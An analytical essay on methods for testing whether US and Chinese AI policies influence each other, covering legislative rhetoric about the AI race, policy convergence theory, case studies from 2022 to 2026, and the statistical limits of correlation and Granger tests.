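Individual AI bills are easy to find. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list, includes a clearly restrictive bill from Senator Josh Hawley to decouple American AI capabilities from China. AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2025* (2025) lists a House bill, with three cosponsors from each party, that would require yearly reports on China's advanced AI. AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) lists a Senate bill with nearly the same name, introduced in August 2026. A title search would count these two bills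 as separate signs of interest, though the second may simply continue the first.

A proper count could start from an existing list of AI bills, such as those maintained by Steptoe and the American Action Forum, a think tank. A researcher would search each bill for China and terms that stand in for it, classify the purpose of each reference, and divide the count by the total number of AI bills on the list. The search would need to cover the full text because the trackers' summaries can omit a single sentence in a bill's findings that mentions China. The researcher would also need to decide in advance whether to include bills on chip exports, since one tracker may list them as AI policy and another as trade.

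### The race argument in both parties

Hearings show how legislators use references to the other country. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024, coding statements of up to six lines and grouping them into recurring themes. One theme was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

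Speakers there often cited China as a warning. Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce "the core values of the Chinese Communist Party" and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

Leach selected representative passages and did not count references to China, so the study describes the argument but doesn't measure how common it was. The hearings could still be used for a count. They ran to 15 hours, or about 135,000 words at 150 words a minute, so 27 references, for example, would be a rate of 2 per 10,000 words. Witnesses would need a separate count from senators, because Gupta and most of the other industry witnesses were speaking for companies.

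By 2026 both parties routinely used the AI race with China to argue for their policies. Republicans used it to call for lighter regulation, and Guthrie declared an "AI arms race with China" while his committee considered letting the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, used the race to argue for more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to criticize the Trump administration for allowing exports of some less advanced AI chips to China and to call for tighter limits.

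All of these references serve the same function, presenting the other country as a rival to beat, but they support different policies. A coder should therefore add a second field for the policy each reference supports. Otherwise, a rise in rivalry language might be mistaken for a rise in support for acceleration, even if part of it came from people who wanted export controls. Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, doubted how much the phrase still meant, calling it "commonplace" and asking what strategies lay behind it, Roll Call reports.

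Companies and lobbyists also make many such references. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. Lawfare describes advertisements that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand" during the fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws. A count of government references should exclude these texts, even when politicians later repeat them.

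### How Chinese documents refer to the United States

There seems to be no published count for central Chinese AI documents. A comparison of six major texts gives a first idea. The American texts are Trump's AI orders of January and December 2025 and the AI Action Plan. The Chinese texts are the Global AI Governance Initiative, the global action plan of July 2025 and the AI Plus opinions. A document counts as citing the other country if its main text names that country or its government, ruling party or companies.

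| | Names the other country | Refers to it only indirectly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three American texts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three Chinese texts | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Of the six documents, only the Action Plan names the other country. Trump's December order mentions "a race with adversaries" without naming China. The only indirect reference to the United States in the Chinese documents is the 2023 initiative's passage on monopolies and coercive measures.

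The difference is smaller than one would expect from the rhetoric in Congress, because American presidents also tend to leave China's name out of formal AI orders. Six documents are too few to establish a reliable rate, and the result depends on which documents are chosen. The gap would widen if the count included American chip export rules, which name China, and narrow if it included diplomatic statements such as the one on the Geneva talks.

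Indirect phrases are harder to count than names. Chinese officials often criticise "certain countries", or "small yards with high fences", a phrase borrowed from an American official's description of the chip controls. American officials use indirect phrases too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance, in Paris in February 2025, accused "some authoritarian regimes" of using stolen AI for surveillance and propaganda. Coders should record such phrases in a separate column and require evidence from the surrounding text that they refer to the other country.

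General talk of competition is weaker still. China's 2017 national AI plan aims to strengthen "national competitiveness", but the passage, quoted by the Lowy Institute, names no rival. In 2018 Xi Jinping called for China to hold the "high ground" in core AI technologies, a phrase Abiri also cites. Both statements show that Chinese leaders wanted to compete, but not which country's policy they were answering. Counting them as references to the United States would mean assuming that they were answering US policy.

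Outside government, Chinese writers name the United States freely. An article from a centre at Fudan University lists US technology controls by name, starting with Trump's first term. The central plans therefore leave out the United States because of the kind of document they are, and coders who mixed in academic texts would miss the omission.

### Is the race mainly a Western story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, starts his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* from the point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In the strong form of the AI race story, they are racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which would give the winner lasting dominance. He argues that this story is "nearly exclusively promoted in the West", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues,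 2025). He makes the same case for a wider audience in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, adds evidence from Chinese policy:

- The AI Plus opinions make no mention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.
- The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it.
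- Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require.

Some evidence counts against Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI, and China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. This evidence is compatible with the claim if it means that the Chinese state has not publicly joined a race to superintelligence, but not if it means that China isn't competing with the United States in AI at all.

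The more serious reply is that Chinese leaders deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from its public messaging, as Abiri notes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) largely accepts Ó hÉigeartaigh's view but includes the same reservation, saying that China does not seem to be racing, "at any rate in public". A government that wanted to race without alarming its rival would publish much the same documents as one that did not want to race.

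Public discussion in China may also understate rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines 61 Chinese sources on well-known Western essays about AI. The sources consistently softened or left out passages that named China or its ruling party as an adversary. They were reports and online discussions, not government plans, so they show only that writers can leave rivalry out of a text while still having it in mind.

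Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore strongest where it relies on what China does, because computing centres and budgets are hard to hide completely, while leaving a country's name out of a plan is easy. American actions also cast doubt on Washington's rhetoric about a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed that rhetoric.

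### Citation without influence, and influence without citation

A politician can cite China in support of a policy already chosen. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI order well before DeepSeek released R1. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind" the order. Someone coding these statements would record a reference to a Chinese model alongside a major change in American policy, even though the decision preceded the model's release.

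The race argument is also older than the policies it is now used to support. Roll Call reports that Senator Ted Cruz warned of losing AI leadership to China at a hearing in 2016. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that he argued in September 2025 that beating China should take priority over regulating AI. He made the argument under three presidents, so it cannot by itself explain why policy changed under one of them. Other evidence is needed to show whether rivalry pushes governments to deregulate.

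One text can also influence another without being cited. In late 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made safety commitments resembling those that AI developers had made at the Seoul summit that May. The ideas could easily have spread through the Chinese company Zhipu, which had signed the Seoul commitments. A count of cross-references would miss any such influence unless the later text named the earlier one. The resemblance does not prove influence, though, since companies facing the same risks might settle on the same tests. The example also concerns companies and an international summit, so it is weak evidence of whether the US government influenced China's.

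How much a citation tells an analyst depends on how often officials would have made it anyway. Bayes' rule puts this in a formula:

odds of influence after seeing the text = odds before × (chance of such a text if there was influence / chance of such a text if there was none)

The table uses invented figures and starts from a 20 per cent chance that the other government influenced a given policy.

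| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the other country if influenced | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of naming it if not influenced | 40% | 2% |
| Chance of influence if the text names it | 27% | 38% |
| Chance of influence if the text is silent | 14% | 19.5% |

American officials mention China so often that any one reference raises the estimate only a little. A Chinese reference to the United States would be more informative because it is rare. When a Chinese document does not mention the United States, the estimate barely changes, since most Chinese documents would not mention it in either case. The real percentages are unknown, but the pattern holds whenever one government routinely names its rival and the other hardly ever does.

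Specific references are better evidence of influence than general ones. "We must beat China" fits almost any policy, but a passage that describes a particular Chinese rule and proposes an American equivalent would be hard to explain without some influence. Such a passage would be stronger evidence if the people who made the decision wrote it beforehand. References to companies should be counted separately from references to policy. The bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices followed the company's rise, so it shows Congress reacting to a Chinese product rather than to Chinese policy.

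## Telling mutual influence from independent responses

A gap between two countries' policies can narrow without either government reacting to the other. Holzinger and Knill distinguish five causes of convergence:

- **Imposition:** a more powerful government or institution forces a country to adopt a policy, for example as a condition of a loan.
- **Harmonisation:** governments comply with the same international law.
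- **Regulatory competition:** governments adjust their rules because strict ones could cost their companies business.
- **Communication:** governments learn from or copy each other, with no pressure beyond the information itself.
- **Independent problem-solving:** governments face the same problem and respond alike, as strangers open umbrellas in the same rainstorm.

Holzinger and Knill mainly predict how far and how widely policies will converge. The table extends their reasoning to the evidence each cause should leave.

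| Cause | Timing | Wording | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposition | Change follows a demand | Close to the imposed model | Only countries under the same pressure change |
| Harmonisation | Changes cluster around a treaty's deadlines | Terms from the treaty | Other members change |
| Regulatory competition | Change follows a rival's change, or lobbying about it | Similar strictness, perhaps in different words | Competitors in the same markets change |
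| Communication | Change follows a meeting or publication, sometimes by years | Borrowed terms, definitions or numbers | Countries in the same networks change |
| Independent problem-solving | Change follows the problem | Alike only in general terms | Any country with the problem may change |

Imposition and harmonisation explain little about US and Chinese AI policy. Neither government can force an AI law on the other, and Holzinger and Knill, in *Theoretical framework*, call such imposition by a single country very rare. No treaty commits the two to the same AI rules. Both joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but according to Abiri, its only firm commitment was to meet again.

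Regulatory competition fits better, though in an unusual form. The standard theory concerns companies that might move abroad or lose sales to foreign producers. Some AI companies do use that argument, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it told the White House that energy shortages might force American developers to relocate overseas. But the larger worry in Washington and Beijing is that the other country will gain a technological lead, which could matter even if no company moved.

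Independent problem-solving also needs a looser definition here. Holzinger and Knill assume that governments know nothing of each other's choices, but American and Chinese officials can read each other's rules. A government's response should count as independent if it would have acted the same way had the other done nothing.

### Which causes mattered for environmental policy

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, tested harmonisation, communication and regulatory competition with data Holzinger had used earlier. The data covered 40 environmental policies in 24 countries, including the United States but not China. Comparing every country with every other gave 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs.

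For each pair of countries, the study checked whether both had a policy, whether they used the same instrument, and how close their settings (such as emissions limits) were. Not every policy had all three features, so there were 89 items to compare. Average similarity rose from 4 per cent in 1970 to 14 per cent in 1980, 29 per cent in 1990 and 56 per cent in 2000.

They then used regressions with 828 observations to explain how much each pair converged in each decade. They measured harmonisation by joining the same international institutions, weighted by the institutions' power to bind members, and by common membership of the European Union (EU). They measured communication by shared membership of institutions, weighted by how much and how long members had interacted, and competition by trade and economic openness.

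| Measure | Cause | Added similarity over a decade | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the same institutions | Harmonisation | 4.0 points | Yes |
| Both in the EU | Harmonisation | 3.0 points | No, only at 10% |
| Shared membership of institutions | Communication | 3.6 points | Yes |
| Trade between the two | Competition | 1.1 points | No |
| Economic openness | Competition | 0.4 points | No |

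Each figure, except the one for EU membership, is the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that factor, with the others held constant. Among the domestic factors, similar cultures and incomes were linked to somewhat more convergence within a pair, while green parties made no clear difference.

Harmonisation and communication therefore mattered about equally, and competition hardly mattered at all. This result is weak evidence against a race to the bottom in AI. Holzinger and colleagues warn that environmental policy started almost from nothing in the 1970s, and they cite research in which competition did drive tax policy. They also suggest that governments may have agreed common rules because they expected a race to the bottom. In that case, competition would have mattered without showing up in the trade figures.

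Communication made countries more likely to adopt the same kinds of policy, but its estimated effect on the similarity of their exact settings was slightly negative. An American and a Chinese rule could therefore have influenced each other even if their thresholds differ.

The same design cannot test US–China influence directly, because the two countries form only one pair. A researcher could score AI policy in 20 countries, which would give 190 pairs, and test whether the United States and China converged more than their trade and shared institutions would predict. The pairs would not be independent, though, because a policy change in one country would affect all 19 pairs that include it.

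### Rivalry, confidence and elections

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that rivalry drives policy in both countries. Officials come to hold what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained is worth more to national security than the safety given up for it. They call for fewer rules, and each country's acceleration gives the other a reason to accelerate.

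The American evidence includes Senator Cruz's advice to beat China by outracing it instead of adopting "European-style regulations". When Trump replaced Biden's policy in January 2025, the White House said the Biden requirements threatened American technological leadership. China's ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that "a certain developed country" was pursuing technological hegemony. Abiri thinks competition was part of why China softened its generative AI rules that month, but notes that China kept its controls on content.

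This evidence, like the race rhetoric in Congress, does not show whether rivalry caused deregulation. Abiri also thinks the belief persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight. If those companies would have lobbied against the rules anyway, competition with China may have made their arguments more persuasive without changing what they wanted. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, so the rivalry also existed when Biden tightened the rules.

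Singer and Sheehan explain Chinese policy by technological confidence and economic growth. The table sets their four periods against both.

| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Tighter control |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer approach |
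| From early 2025 | Strong | Weak | Faster adoption and some tighter control |

Singer and Sheehan say that confidence and growth moved together until 2025. But growth was steady in the first period, when there were few rules, so confidence fits the record better. Their account also doesn't clearly predict the last period, when the two factors point in opposite directions. With only four periods, other explanations could fit equally well.

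Fear of unemployment is one factor that could push China toward caution whatever Washington does. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that worries about AI displacing workers have risen sharply over two years and now appear in policy documents.

Singer and Sheehan cite mainly domestic causes, but they also include American ones. ChatGPT, an American product, convinced Chinese leaders that they had fallen behind. In October 2022 the US government also restricted exports of advanced chips, which seemed to threaten China's whole AI industry. The damage turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the restrictions. But nobody knew that at the time, and Chinese leaders became more willing to give up some control to catch up.

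If the chip controls helped to soften Chinese AI rules, then American trade policy influenced Chinese AI policy, but American AI regulation may have had no effect. An analyst should record foreign technology, export controls and foreign AI rules as separate causes, because "American influence" could otherwise mean anything from the popularity of an American chatbot to a law copied from the United States.

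The change of president explains much of the shift in US policy in January 2025. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on his first day. But an election cannot explain his June 2026 order on frontier models, which moved some way back toward caution.

### Five tests for influence

The order of events can rule out some claims of influence, because a policy cannot respond to something its drafters did not know about. It cannot prove influence, because the government that acted first may simply have worked faster. Adoption dates can also mislead. China published a draft of its labelling rules in September 2024 and adopted them in March 2025, so the adoption date alone would make them look like a response to Trump's repeal. Governments also act on what they expect a rival to do, so a response can come before the action it responds to.

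Two governments that both require safety tests may have come up with the idea independently. If both choose the same unusual number, one probably took it from the other or both took it from a third source. For example, the Chinese standards framework has a tier at roughly 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden's order used that threshold in 2023, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Nothing about the technology makes 10²⁶ the obvious choice, so the match suggests an American source, which could be Biden's order, California's law or the research literature. The match does not show that China would have had no such tier without that source.

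Broad similarities are weaker evidence of influence than specific ones. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China’s AI Strategy* argues that the Trump administration is copying some of China's data policies by creating a unified federal data set. The administration may have learned from China, but many governments have wanted to join up their databases. To show influence, an analyst would need a more specific match, or an official who cited the Chinese system.

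If third countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan and EU members change policy at the same time as the United States and China, a common shock becomes a more likely explanation. Suppose the American strictness score falls by 3 points while the third countries' scores fall by an average of 1. Subtracting the common movement leaves a 2-point fall specific to the United States. If the other countries are a fair comparison, Chinese influence could explain at most those 2 points, and an election could account for all of them instead.

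The rivalry between the United States and China may also affect the policies of US allies. In 2025 these allies appeared to move together toward acceleration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, Japan passed a law to promote AI, and the European Commission set out to make Europe a global leader in the technology. Abiri reports that Washington pressed its allies to deregulate, and European officials also feared falling behind both powers. Subtracting the allies' movement could therefore remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

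One test of influence is whether a government reacts when the other reverses a policy. If it adopted a rule because of that policy, it should reconsider the rule when the policy disappears. The test works best when the reversal has a purely domestic cause, such as an election. Otherwise the same outside event might have changed both countries' policies. A government may also keep a rule after the original reason for it has gone, so a lack of reaction is weaker evidence against influence than a prompt reaction is for it.

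Internal memos, early drafts and interviews can show what officials considered and what they would have done without the other country's influence. The American record is fairly rich and includes public hearings and published company submissions. For China, researchers have little beyond public messages and successive versions of rules. This imbalance can bias a comparison, because an analyst will find more evidence of China's influence on Washington than of Washington's influence on Beijing, even if the two are equally strong.

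### ChatGPT, November 2022

China published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release and the final version in July 2023. Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, so the Chinese rules could have influenced the order, but not the reverse.

The wording gives little support to the idea that one government influenced the other. Both responded to generative AI, but the filings China required and the reports Biden required covered different systems and addressed different harms. Holzinger and Knill expect this kind of loose similarity when governments solve problems independently.

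Other countries also acted on AI in 2023. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit that November, and the G7 countries drew up their own code of conduct. A common shock explains all this activity more simply than Beijing's influence on Washington does.

ChatGPT was a shock to both countries at the same time, but American officials learned from it that their companies were ahead, while Chinese officials learned that theirs were behind. If confidence makes governments stricter, the same event could push the United States toward caution and China toward acceleration.

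Singer and Sheehan report that scholars in China held roundtables on the April draft and that Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied to soften it. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the argument in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Domestic groups did the persuading, but the American lead probably made officials more willing to listen.

### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

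R1 came out on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The timing was very unlucky for the reversal test, because the repeal was otherwise close to ideal, having resulted from an American election rather than from Chinese actions.

China's next policies do little to show which of the rival accounts is right. If Abiri is right, American deregulation should have pushed China to loosen its rules. Singer and Sheehan's account supports no firm prediction, because the confidence that R1 brought favoured tighter control while the weak economy favoured growth. China then adopted the labelling rules in March and the AI Plus opinions in August. Chinese officials may have been responding to these pressures or carrying out existing plans. The labelling rules, at least, were already under way, since a draft appeared in September 2024.

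In the United States, R1 cannot have caused the repeal, and it is an unlikely cause of Trump's order of 23 January. The model was only three days old then, and it became front-page news on 27 January, when American technology shares fell. R1 could have influenced the AI Action Plan in July, which names China and supports open models. Researchers would need to compare drafts from before and after R1, or interview the people who wrote them, to establish that it did.

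### The safety alarms of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

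Coding the ministry's remarks as China rejecting caution could be a mistake, because Amodei's essay also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger and supported restrictions on chip sales to China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents them mainly as a reply to the part about chips. A government could object to that part and still favour slower development. The ministry was also answering a company executive, so its statement is weak evidence of how China responds to US government policy.

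China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework two days after Amodei's essay, on the same day as the ministry's remarks. A yearly schedule explains the timing better than the alarm does, because versions 1.0 and 2.0 also came out in September, in 2024 and 2025, and officials can hardly have written the new version in two days. A dataset of events might still record the framework as a response to the alarm because it came so soon after the essay.

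Chinese concern about safety also predates the alarms. Two years earlier, Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still linked to geopolitical competition.

Later reactions were mixed. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao had called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition in February 2025, so the alarms seem to have changed his position little. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang describe the wider mood in China's technology and policy circles as sceptical, short of rejection, and similar to reactions in the United States. A common shock would produce this kind of similarity, with both countries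 reacting to the same public debate.

The clearest case of direct contact came at the end of September, when Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

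The agreement does not require either government to change its domestic rules, so it falls under communication rather than harmonisation. It may still provide evidence of influence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If the term starts to appear in Chinese plans, the summit will be the obvious source. Any effect on the rules could take much longer. The 2008 study assumed that communication works gradually and measured its effects over decades.

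### What 16 quarters can establish

An analyst could also score both countries' policies every quarter and test whether the scores move together. There are 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026. With 16 independent observations, a correlation has to be above about 0.50 or below about -0.50 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Like monthly scores, however, quarterly ones mostly repeat the previous value. Autocorrelation measures this persistence, as the correlation between each quarter's score and the previous one's. If the two series have autocorrelations a and b, a common approximation for the effective number of observations is:

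effective number = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

If both are 0.8, then ab is 0.64 and the effective number is 16 × 0.36 / 1.64, or about 3.5. To be significant, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 with four independent observations and 0.997 with three. Two governments could therefore influence each other strongly without the correlation reaching significance. The analyst would need 73 quarters of data, or more than 18 years, to get the equivalent of 16 independent observations.

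Using the dates of major changes instead of quarterly scores avoids some of this problem, but coincidences are still common. Suppose China makes four major changes in 16 quarters, each followed by a quarter without one, and the United States makes three in different quarters. If the American changes fall at random, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one lands in the quarter right after a Chinese change, and a 14 per cent chance that two or more do. The pattern would be significant only if all three did, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

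### Granger tests and the arms race

Economists often use a Granger test to ask whether one series helps to predict another. For American policy, the simplest version is:

US score this quarter = α + β × last quarter's US score + γ × last quarter's Chinese score + error

If γ differs significantly from zero, past Chinese policy "Granger-causes" American policy. Despite the name, this means only that past Chinese policy helps predict American policy. For example, China responded to ChatGPT within months and the United States took almost a year, so Chinese policy could appear to predict American policy even if neither government had paid any attention to the other.

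The test also needs more data than the years 2023 to 2026 can provide. Allowing for a delay of one quarter leaves 15 usable observations to estimate three coefficients. Allowing for delays of up to a year leaves 12 observations to estimate nine coefficients, so the model could fit almost any pattern. Testing only shorter delays leaves more observations but would miss the response of a government that needs a year to write a rule.

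Political scientists had the same difficulty with the Cold War. Many started from a model by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each country's military spending responds to the other's:

change in US spending = k × Soviet spending − a × US spending + g

Here k is the strength of the reaction, a is the restraining effect of the cost, and g is lasting hostility or ambition. The Soviet Union has a matching equation. Even with decades of yearly budgets, many researchers found little sign that the two countries were reacting to each other. A country's own past spending usually predicted its next budget better than its rival's spending did, partly because budgets change slowly.

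John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in *Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race* (1988) that competent governments anticipate each other, so there can be an arms race even when one side's past spending does not help predict the other's. If Washington expects a Soviet increase and raises its budget in the same year, last year's Soviet spending adds nothing to a forecast of American spending. American and Chinese officials can anticipate each other's AI policies in the same way, especially when election platforms and draft rules announce them months ahead. A negative Granger test would therefore be poor evidence that the two countries' policies are independent.

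Revisions to the Soviet figures caused a further problem. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make, not because Soviet forces had suddenly doubled. A researcher who used the corrected figures for earlier years would have been testing whether American officials reacted to numbers they did not yet have.

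Analysts of AI policy should record what each government could have known at the time as well as what was later found to be true. For example, a dataset that gave the US chip controls of October 2022 a low score because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips would miss the alarm the controls caused in Beijing, which is what could have changed Chinese policy.
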